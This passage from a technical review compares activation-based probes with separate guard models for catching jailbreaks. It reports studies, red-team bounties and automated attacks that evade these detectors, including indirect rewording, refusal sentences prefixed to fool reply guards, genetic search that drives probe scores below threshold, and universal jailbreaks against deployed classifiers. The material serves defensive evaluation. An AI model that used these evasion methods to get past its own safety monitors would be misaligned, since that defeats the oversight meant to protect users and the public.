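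The ranking reversed when the detectors had to judge replies as they were being generated. The fine-tuned guard caught 57.5% of harmful replies and flagged 16.3% of safe ones, while a probe with a rolling average caught 91.3% and flagged 1.7%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a four-billion-parameter guard designed for partial replies, caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%, so the probe's advantage over the fine-tuned guard doesn't show that a detector needs the protected model's internal state to judge partial replies.

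Zibakhsh and colleagues also found a large benefit from adapting the backbone. They trained a small neural-network probe on three layers of Qwen3 0.6B, using the same data and labels as an adapter on the same model. The probe's F1 was 72.5 on replies and 81.3 on prompts, compared with 81.5 and 86.7 for the adapter. Both detectors used the same backbone and had the same access to the protected model's state, so neither factor can explain the difference.

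The gains therefore seem to come mainly from good features and from training that adapts them to the task. Reusing the protected model provides a strong backbone with little extra compute, but these experiments give little reason to think that its activations are better than another model's for detecting ordinary jailbreaks. A direct test would be to train the same detector on activations from the protected model and from an unrelated model of similar ability, then compare the two detectors on attack families left out of training.

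## Matched-prompt experiments: does a probe repeat the model's mistakes?

If a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless in the protected model's activations, it may get past a probe for the same reason it gets past the model. Researchers test this with matched prompts, which are differently worded versions of one request. They compare which versions the detector flags with which versions the model answers.

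### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Jailbreaks change the model's activations. Researchers often represent refusal as a direction, which they find by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, at the formatting tokens after the instruction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that the last token's activations aligned markedly less with this direction when the request was inside a jailbreak. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that successful jailbreaks also weakened the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. Jailbreaks that weakened this signal more did not clearly work more often, so weakening it is probably not the only way that jailbreaks succeed.

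Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness signal at the last instruction token and a separate refusal signal at the last formatting token. The case for probes depends largely on these signals being separate. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between their directions is only about 0.1, where 1 would mean identical and 0 perpendicular.

To show that the directions have different effects, the researchers steered the model by adding each direction to the activations of harmless instructions. They appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction left it at "No", which the researchers take to mean that the model still judged the instruction harmless.

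That last step is less certain because "No" is also a typical refusal word. In Zhao and colleagues' slides, steering along the refusal direction also changed the answer for a bomb-making request from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction may make "No" more likely for any request, in which case the answer is weak evidence of the model's judgment.

The researchers turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called *Latent Guard*. It stores two average activation vectors at every layer, one for 100 harmful prompts and one for 100 harmless prompts. To score a new prompt, it subtracts the prompt's cosine similarity to the harmless average from its similarity to the harmful average at each layer, then averages the results over the layers. It flags prompts that score 0 or more.

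On persuasion jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. But every prompt in this test was harmful, so a detector could score well by flagging almost everything, and the detectors were not compared at the same false-positive rate. The harmfulness signal remained when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions, an attack that would disable a probe of the refusal signal.

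*HARC* tested PAIR as well as the role-play and programming-code attacks described earlier. In PAIR, a second language model revises the prompt after each refusal. Under PAIR, the harmfulness signal fell and the refusal signal rose. With both PAIR and the role-play attack, the two signals became strong again once the model was writing its reply. A probe that also runs during the reply may therefore catch some attacks that a probe run only on the prompt misses.

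### Measuring whether a score follows the model's decision

Mishra and colleagues tested the idea behind Latent Guard on 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. They built 38 activation-based detectors, including Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions. The detectors differed in their training data and in whether they read the last instruction token or the last formatting token.

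They write the mixture of judgment and plan in a detector's score as

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise.

The *judgment* reflects features of the request that are relevant to harm, such as its topic and the act requested, and the *plan* is the protected model's tendency to refuse. Even a score that depends mostly on the plan can detect many harmful prompts, including some that the model nearly refused.

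The weights a and b can't be estimated directly, because the model forms its plan from many of the same features. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts on which two models disagreed. For models A and B, they took only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's score for detecting A's refusals among these prompts, and π_BA the AUROC of B's score for detecting B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

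Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Suppose A alone refuses two prompts and B alone refuses two others. A guard that reads only text gives each prompt the same score whichever model it protects, say 0.9 and 0.6 for A's prompts and 0.7 and 0.2 for B's. A's prompts score higher in three of the four possible pairs, so π_AB is 0.75, π_BA is 0.25 and Π is 0. Any score that ignores the protected model also gives a Π of 0. If each model's score perfectly followed its own refusals, Π would be 1. The most direct measure of the plan, the probability that the reply opens with a refusal word, gives a Π of only 0.45 to 0.49 because the refusal labels are noisy.

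On 1,048 prompts chosen to produce disagreement, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last formatting token. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two positions carry different signals. At the formatting token, the link with the model's decision appeared about 40–50% of the way through the layers and grew stronger in later ones. However, any part of the plan that all the models share would also cancel out, so a Π near 0 does not prove that a score reflects judgment.

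Zhao and colleagues chose these positions after observing that models refuse less when the formatting tokens are missing. Mishra and colleagues were less able to confirm that observation. They repeated the experiment on 18 models and found that refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent. With Llama 3 8B, removing the tokens raised the number of harmful requests counted as accepted from 39 to 226, but the share of those that the model actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

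### More independent, but less robust

Mishra and colleagues compared detectors on 2,248 reworded prompts. The harmful ones included requests with slang, misspellings or a persuasive justification, as well as jailbreaks. The harmless ones included ordinary questions in the same jailbreak wrapping and innocent requests containing violent words. Almost every detector was near perfect on unaltered prompts, so only the reworded ones could show differences between them.

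The researchers treated each model's refusals as a detector. The median refusal rate was 32.1% on harmful prompts and 4.5% on harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every other detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The linear probes and the two simple text classifiers were trained on 2,000 examples per class, while Latent Guard used its original 100.

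| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Π |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | n/a |
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 22.5% | 0.05 |
| Latent Guard, last formatting token | 43.9% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe, last instruction token | 31.5% | 0.09 |
| Linear probe, last formatting token | 30.1% | 0.12 |
| Word-count classifier | 23.9% | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 32.7% | 0 |
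| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 0 |

(The sentence-embedding classifier uses a small separate model to turn each prompt into one vector, then fits a linear classifier to the vectors.)

Latent Guard at the last formatting token caught a median of 43.9% of harmful prompts across the 15 models, 12 points above the median for refusal. The difference between these medians overstates the typical gain, since the median gain within a model was 7.4 points. Latent Guard was clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

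The gain seems to come from reading the model's decision more finely than a yes-or-no refusal label does. Four detectors built as refusal directions caught 40–45% at the same position. More training on harm labels made the linear probe worse, though it should have helped a detector that measured judgment. With 100 examples per class, the probe beat refusal by 8.2 points and had a Π of 0.25. With 2,000, it trailed refusal by 2.5 points and its Π was 0.12. Across all 38 detectors, those with Π of at least 0.25 gained 4 to 10 points over refusal, while those with Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3.

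Part of the gain also reflects how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for set phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. In an audit of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. The model had probably already given at least partly safe replies to many of the extra prompts that Latent Guard caught. But the researchers sampled 12 of the replies to these extra prompts, and three or four appeared to comply fully, so some of the catches were real successes.

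Detectors that read the last instruction token depended less on the model's decision to refuse but performed worse on reworded prompts. Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the word-count classifier, which scored higher in every model. The word-count classifier had more training data, but Latent Guard reached only 0.65 when it had the same 2,000 examples per class. When both were set to the same false-positive rate as the model's refusals, they caught about the same share of harmful prompts, so the word-count classifier's advantage was mostly at higher false-positive rates.

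Better probes at this position did about as well as the sentence-embedding classifier. Their one clear advantage over it was on persuasion, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher. When the threshold was set using only harmless requests containing violent words, the probes caught far more attacks than refusal did. But at that threshold the linear probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in jailbreak wrapping, compared with 4% for refusal.

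A harmless request for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay shows how the positions differ. Llama 3 8B answered, but Latent Guard flagged the prompt at the last instruction token, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma 3 12B wrongly refused, and Latent Guard repeated that mistake by flagging the prompt, but only at the last formatting token.

The study did not test probes that pool scores over many tokens, as Google's and Anthropic's do, so its results apply most directly to detectors that read one token.

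### Llama Guard 3 on the same prompts

Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.81, higher than Latent Guard's at the last instruction token in every model. At the median, it caught 6.8 points more than refusal did. This was close to Latent Guard's gain at the last formatting token, though Llama Guard 3 had no information about how the protected model would respond.

The guard did particularly well on prompts where harmful and harmless requests had the same jailbreak wrapping. At its normal threshold, it missed 43% of the harmful prompts and flagged 7% of the harmless ones. These error rates add up to 50 points, compared with 100 for random guessing. Latent Guard's total was between 78 and 96 points, depending on the model.

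Persuasion was the exception. Of the requests Llama Guard flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% when they included a persuasive justification. Its ranking of prompts hardly changed, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the requests it missed. This probably explains much of the 17.8% in Zhao and colleagues' test, where Latent Guard seemed much better.

Mishra and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe that reads the prompt against a written definition of harm. At the same false-positive rate as the model's own refusals, Jev caught 66.8% of harmful prompts. It caught 52% of the harmful prompts the model had answered, compared with 19% for Llama Guard and 18% for Latent Guard at the last formatting token. TypeSafe has not published Jev's size or training data, so the result shows what a text-only detector can achieve but not how much one would cost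 to run.

### A filter that mostly blocks failed attacks

Luo and colleagues tested whether a score trained to detect harmful requests can also detect successful attacks. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and wrote two versions of each, one plain and one inside a jailbreak template. Llama 3.1 8B responded to every version, and Llama Guard 3 classified which responses were harmful.

Their score came from attention patterns, not from a linear probe on activation vectors. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which control how much information one token takes from each earlier token. The researchers inserted three trained vectors at a fixed place near the start of the input and measured how much the last token attended to them in 20 heads. A set of decision trees turned these measurements into the score. Because the vectors stay in one place, adding a template doesn't change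 where the researchers measure attention.

The template raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output from 5% to 27%, while the score's AUROC for detecting harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803.

Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded mostly scored lower than the 73 that failed. The AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.220, well below chance. When the researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of about 5%, the filter blocked 31 of the failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the successful ones (14.8%). The other 65 requests got through, and 23 of them produced harmful output.

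The filter reduced harmful replies from 27 to 23 and blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false-positive rate. However, most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway. The same reversal appeared on the plain requests, so the template did not create it. One would expect this if the model tends to refuse requests whose internal signals look harmful and answer those whose signals look safe.

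Three further results help show how general the problem is:

- A score based on ordinary attention, with no inserted vectors, showed the same reversal, and so did one based on the model's tendency to begin with a refusal.
- On Qwen the reversal was even stronger. On Mistral the ranking was close to chance, but Mistral answered 68% of the harmful requests without any template, so there was little for a jailbreak to change.
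- With seven stronger attack methods against Llama, the score never ranked successful attacks reliably above failures. All these tests drew on the same 200 requests, though, and the researchers estimate that their combined evidence is worth only about 2.5 independent tests.

Llama Guard's score for the prompt predicted attack success with an AUROC of 0.507, about chance, so it did not tend to be higher for attacks that would fail. On 350 other jailbreaks, its AUROC was 0.625, while the attention score's was 0.359. These comparisons may overstate Llama Guard's performance because it also judged the replies. If it tends to classify a topic as harmful, it may flag both the prompt and the reply.

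The model contained the information needed to predict whether an attack would succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a readout on the same measurements, but with labels for whether the attack had worked. Its AUROC on disguised harmful requests was 0.930, and 0.875 when they left the template family used for testing out of the training data. On a separate collection of jailbreaks it fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a word-count classifier.

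Training on outcomes therefore appears promising as a fix, at least for similar templates. But the researchers point out that earlier probes trained on attack success sometimes did worse than chance on other attack families. Collecting the labels also requires running attacks against the protected model, and a new version may answer different attacks.

### When the last token loses the signal

A probe can also miss a disguised request because of which tokens it reads. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on three models, using the same harmful requests in plain form and in jailbreak templates. The probes read only the final token of the prompt, and their training data contained no jailbreaks. Doda also tested a *trajectory model*, which uses the activations at every token of the user's text. It compares how well the sequence of activations fits typical harmful prompts and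 typical harmless ones. The "alarming harmless" prompts in the table come from XSTest.

| Protected model | Final-token probe: plain requests caught | Final-token probe: disguised requests caught | Final-token probe: alarming harmless flagged | Trajectory model: disguised requests caught | Trajectory model: alarming harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
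| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

Lowering the threshold to catch more disguised requests would have raised false-positive rates that were already high. Making the probe larger did not reliably help either. With 16 times as many internal units, it caught slightly more on Llama and Mistral but only 55.7% on OLMo.

Doda then ran the same probe at earlier tokens. Wherever the original request could be located inside a missed jailbreak, the probe gave a high score there. This suggests that the template kept the probe from detecting the request at the final token but not at earlier ones. However, the probe also gave a high score somewhere in every XSTest prompt, which weakens this evidence. Flagging any prompt with at least one high-scoring token would have caught all the jailbreaks but also blocked all the harmless prompts.

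The trajectory model is better evidence that the information survives, since it was trained on the same plain prompts as the probe and made fewer mistakes of both kinds. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool and did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. Its performance is consistent with the results from Google and Anthropic, where changing how a probe combined tokens greatly changed how many attacks it missed. Doda did not compare the misses with the model's replies, so the experiment shows that disguise affects these probes, but not whether they failed on the same prompts as the model.

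### Guards also miss the requests that models answer

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) compared guards and activation-based detectors on requests that Gemma 4 31B answered and on those it refused. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version, and judges checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

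The indirect versions could still get harmful answers to the original requests. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered an indirect version of each. For 86% of these, two graders independently found at least one answer that was harmful as a response to the original request.

Karne set each detector to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary WildChat prompts. The table shows what share of the indirect requests each one caught.

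| Detector | Caught, when Gemma refused | Caught, when Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

Every detector caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it didn't refuse. The guard models don't read Gemma's activations, so reading them can't be the only cause of this difference. Karne argues that models and detectors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. The harmfulness signal inside both Gemma and Qwen3Guard fell as the wording softened.

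Karne tested this cause by steering Qwen3Guard along a "bluntness" direction, the average difference between its activations for the blunt and indirect versions of a request. Adding that difference to its activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged. A direction found from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%, and a random direction had no effect. For this guard, blunt wording was therefore enough to change the verdict without a change in content.

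Fine-tuning can partly correct this problem in guards. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 harmful requests and tested it on other requests. It then caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, but also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced those false positives to 1.1% and the detection rate to 89%. The training also made the guard more likely to flag harmless questions containing alarming words. Karne did not retrain the probes this way, but they might benefit too.

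### Guards that treat refusal wording as safe

Guards that judge replies can make a different mistake involving refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. Of its responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 contained refusals, and every one was labelled harmless. A guard trained on this data could learn to label a reply safe because it opens with an apology, even if harmful instructions follow.

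The researchers inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful replies and left the rest unchanged. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. WildGuard's verdict changed for 37.7% of harmful replies, compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences. The rate was 6.4% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 18.1% for the 1B version. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies had rates of about 5%, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

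Feng and colleagues switched off a small share of the internal components in each of seven guards, which cut the average rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. Most guards still recognised harmful replies and genuine refusals about as well as before. This suggests that the mistake is a removable shortcut rather than an inherent feature of separate guards. A probe trained on replies with the same labels could also learn the shortcut, but the researchers didn't test any probes.

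### How much of the weakness is specific to probes

A detector can match the protected model's refusals without copying them. Obviously harmful requests are easier for every system to recognise, so a guard that reads only text will catch a larger share of the harmful prompts the model refuses than of those it answers. In Mishra and colleagues' study, Llama Guard was about four times as likely to catch a harmful prompt the model refused as one it answered, despite having no access to the model. Karne's gap is therefore mainly evidence of a shared difficulty with indirect wording.

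Only detectors that read a model's internal state can copy that particular model's decision. The disagreement statistic isolates this copying, which is strong for many detectors at the last formatting token and weak at the last instruction token. Moving a probe to the earlier position makes it more independent, but it then has to recognise the reworded request without help from the model's decision. The probes tested so far do this no better than the model's own refusal.

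In Karne's comparison, too, the probes did relatively worse on the requests the model answered. They caught more of the refused requests than any guard, but fewer of the answered ones than every guard except Llama Guard 3. The comparison with WildGuard is the most informative because Karne trained the probes on 3,000 prompts from WildGuard's training collection. WildGuard caught 47% of the answered requests, while the probes caught 21–22%. But WildGuard had far more training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading activations.

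A separate guard is a useful check on the model only if it correctly classifies requests that the model misclassifies. Llama Guard 3 often failed to do so at its usual threshold, while gpt-oss-safeguard and Jev, in their respective tests, each caught about half of the requests that the models answered. The choice of guard can matter more than the choice between a guard and a probe.

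## Attacks aimed at the detectors: red-teaming and automated search

Most of the experiments so far tested detectors on fixed prompts. A real attacker who gets blocked can try again, and one success may be enough. Cunningham and colleagues' probe, for instance, let through about 1.4% of stored attacks. If every new attempt independently had that chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded would be

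1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who keeps rewording an ineffective attack will succeed less often than if the attempts were independent, and one who works out what the detector reacts to will succeed more often. A developer can't use the miss rate on stored attacks to predict which will happen.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much feedback helps an attacker. They gave a language model ten turns to rewrite each of 100 cyberattack requests. After every turn, they told it whether its prompt had passed the detector and whether Gemini's reply was harmful. Ten separate first attempts would have succeeded more often than ten turns of revision, so this attacker benefited from the number of tries rather than the feedback.

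Other attackers seem to gain more by adapting. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against the two models. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over several rounds. The study tested each model as a whole, so it doesn't show which safeguard stopped the fixed disguises.

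Developers can hire people to attack a system (*red-teaming*) or run an automated search for attacks. Human red-teamers invent techniques that no program was built to look for, but they are expensive and find few serious weaknesses, so their results are hard to compare statistically. If they find nothing, the system may still be vulnerable to someone with more time or skill. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has found *universal jailbreaks*, methods that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. But the expert time needed to find them rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, an improvement that a count of broken systems would not show.

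An automated search can attack each detector hundreds of times in the same way, which gives usable success rates. Those rates apply only to the kind of attack the program searches for.

### The first constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's first large red-teaming exercise for these classifiers tested guard models, not probes. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype with guard models on both the prompt and the reply, and about 183 actively took part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No participant got qualifying answers to all ten questions.

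The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so it was far too strict to deploy. The later version, which refused far less, was tested only against prepared attacks in that study. In the best reports against the prototype, attackers also exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers. They asked for information in harmless-sounding terms, or drew out very long replies that happened to include some of the expected details.

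Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bounty programme for the first generation of classifiers in which someone did find a universal jailbreak.

### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues later put four systems through similar red-teaming, with eight weapons questions instead of ten. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever one method got answers to at least six questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

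The first system was the pair of separate classifiers, and the second was the exchange classifier that replaced it. The third was a cascade of a small guard model and a larger one. In the fourth, a probe screened exchanges and passed some to a guard model, and the system combined the two scores for those exchanges. The table gives compute relative to the first system.

| System | Protected model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Relative compute | Real traffic refused |
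|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two guard models | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Serious attacks took a long time to develop. Four methods got the first system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one method did the same to the system with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade of two guards took an average of 33 hours to find. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with a probe and found one high-risk vulnerability. It took 30 hours to find and got answers to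 six or seven of the eight questions.

Even a successful disguise can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of the kind that had worked against the first system. The gap between those scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that damage the answers less.

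#### Small counts and changing conditions

Most of the fall in the vulnerability rate came with the exchange classifier, before Anthropic added a probe. The later fall from 0.0088 to 0.0051 is based on a single vulnerability found in the final system. If that system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two guards, testers would find an average of 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none almost half the time. Even at the first system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but in practice an attacker refines one idea over many attempts, so the uncertainty is larger.

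The protected model also differed between systems, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because earlier results showed that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions. This could easily change the rate, because questions can vary widely in difficulty. In Sharma and colleagues' exercise, the easiest question was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

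Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000 for those two systems and gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which should have helped the attackers. But it paid less for methods that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting them. It also stopped deducting attempts from participants' usage credits, which may have attracted more casual attempts. That would lower the rate per thousand without making the system safer.

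The bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two guards, which outside experts found using automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody reported the same for the system with a probe, but the paper doesn't say whether such experts attacked it as hard.

A count of vulnerabilities also doesn't show how dangerous each one is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that grades the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easily others could obtain them. Even a jailbreak that isn't universal can have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company called potentially narrow and non-universal, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted.

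#### What the attackers faced

The red-teamers never attacked a probe alone. Their results are still indirect evidence about the probe as a first filter, because an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the guard model. An attacker who could reliably keep the score low would have beaten the whole system, and nobody beat it on all eight questions. But the probe only selected exchanges for the guard model to check, so Anthropic could set its threshold low. A probe that blocked users directly would need a much higher threshold and would presumably miss more attacks.

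Anthropic ran the system as a *shadow deployment*, scoring real traffic without affecting users, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Because of its low threshold, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, while the full system flagged 0.05%. The other refusal rates in the table come from each system's first week in use, so they cover different periods and traffic.

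Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. The drop is about a third when compared with the first system in the table, which refused 0.073%. The cascade of two guards refused even less, so the probe's clearest benefit here is the lower compute. Anthropic doesn't report in the paper how many of the flagged exchanges were harmless.

### Forty times less compute, or 1% more

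The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction in compute for the system containing a probe, relative to the exchange classifier (150 / 3.5 is about 43). Anthropic's announcement puts the extra compute at about 1% of the protected model's own, a figure Anthropic calculated for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

The figures are roughly consistent. The original classifiers added 23.7% to the protected model's compute. An exchange classifier that used 50% more compute than they did would add about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. This is only a rough check, because the 23.7% applies to older models. The percentage would be higher for a protected model that uses less compute than Opus 4.0.

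The abstract that Cunningham and colleagues submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports yet another set of figures, with a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 red-teaming queries. These match the figures for the cascade of two guard models, so they describe a system without a probe.

### A probe and a guard attacked separately

Anthropic argues in its announcement that probes are harder to fool than the model itself, because attackers can't easily manipulate the model's internal representations. Anthropic's red-teaming didn't test this directly. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked probes in isolation, but on much weaker models.

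They protected Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, with each of seven safeguards in turn. These included a linear probe on a middle layer, another on an early layer, and an eight-billion-parameter guard model. They set the probes' thresholds to flag about 1% of 805 general instructions. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran a genetic search three times to find a prompt that would pass the detector and make Vicuna comply, giving 300 attempts per detector. In a second attack, a language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote its own prompts.

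| Measure | No detector | Middle-layer probe | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful prompts blocked | n/a | 89% | 98% |
| Genetic-search prompts blocked | n/a | 0% | 96% |
| Genetic search: attempts that got harmful answers | 74% | 73% | 3% |
| Language-model attack: attempts that got harmful answers | 22% | 21% | 19% |

On plain prompts, the middle-layer probe separated harmful requests from similar harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts from the genetic search. Those prompts scored an average of 66 points lower than the plain requests, and the highest score among them was −10.5, below the probe's threshold of −5.2.

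The guard succeeded against the genetic search without blocking far more harmless prompts than the probe did. With either detector, the system refused 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests, including refusals by Vicuna itself. On OR-Bench's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless, the system refused 35% with the guard and 25% with the probe.

Under the language-model attack, the guard's advantage almost disappeared. Of 300 attempts, 67 produced harmful answers with no detector, 62 with the probe and 58 with the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that about 81% of attempts against the guard failed. However, 78% failed with no detector. They suggest that the genetic search's stock phrases made its prompts recognisable as jailbreaks, while the language model reworded the request itself until it looked harmless. The guards in Karne's experiment had similar trouble with indirect wording.

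#### What the probes had learned

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested whether the probes could tell two collections of harmless prompts apart. A detector that responded only to harm should score an AUROC of about 0.5 on this test. The middle-layer probe scored 0.79 and the early-layer probe 0.87. The early-layer probe scored only 0.64 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it had mostly learned to recognise topics or other features of the collections.

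This also made the thresholds unreliable. At the threshold meant to flag about 1% of general instructions, the middle-layer probe flagged 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

### How far the probe's failure generalises

The comparison favored the guard over the probe in two ways. The guard evaluated both the prompt and the reply, while the probe evaluated only the prompt. The genetic search also tested every candidate prompt against the probe but only the most promising ones against the guard, which was too slow to run on them all. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 73% and 3%.

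The probe also failed on this kind of disguise when the attacker had not targeted it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it on 700 prompts from searches against the other safeguards and the unprotected model, and it blocked only 30. Targeting therefore explains less of the probe's failure than the result suggests. In that respect, the result resembles a test on a held-out attack family.

Vicuna is an old model with weak safety training, and a better-trained model might give a probe clearer signals. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. The middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 prompts from the genetic search, all for requests where the search had found no prompt that could pass the probe. The unprotected model had answered only one of those 48 requests. Like the attention-based filter in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the probe was mostly blocking attacks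 that would have failed anyway. Llama 2 is also from 2023, so neither result shows how a probe would perform on a current model.

The probe was also simple. It read a single layer of the prompt's activations. Anthropic's probe reads all layers, covers the reply as well, and was trained on many jailbreak techniques. A probe like Anthropic's might catch the disguises that Alotaibi and Ahmed's missed, but a determined attacker would then look for others.

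Attackers can target both model activations and multi-stage pipelines. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), an adapted attack cut one activation-based detector's detection rate almost to zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite another team that defeated a pipeline of safeguards.

A different design can make such attacks much harder. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke the activation-based detector JBShield, with attacks succeeding up to 53% of the time on Llama 3 8B in settings where JBShield had reported no successes. The paper then introduced a replacement that checks whether the pattern of refusal signals in the model looks normal. Even with full knowledge of the new detector, the paper's strongest attack succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. The paper argues that the attacker's aims conflict, because the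 prompt must weaken the model's refusal signals to get an answer, but the detector will flag the prompt if it disturbs them too much.

This is encouraging for activation-based detectors, but an attacker may still find a better method. Kramár and colleagues at Google are more pessimistic about their own defences, which included more elaborate probes on a much newer model. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite other research arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Their warning covers both probes and cascades that pass uncertain cases to a language model.

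Guard models are vulnerable to automated search as well. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presented a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed constitutional classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The method took months to develop, and each search needed hundreds of thousands of queries on accounts exempt from bans. The repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. AISI therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A detector that judges one exchange at a time cannot do this, whether it reads text or activations.

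## Shared errors and systems that combine both detectors

An operator can use each detector's miss rate and the correlation between their misses to calculate how much a second detector helps. A cascade may lose some of that benefit in order to save compute.

### How often both detectors miss

Suppose a probe misses a share p₁ of attacks, a guard misses a share p₂, and the system blocks an exchange if either one flags it. An attack gets through only if both miss it, which happens for a share

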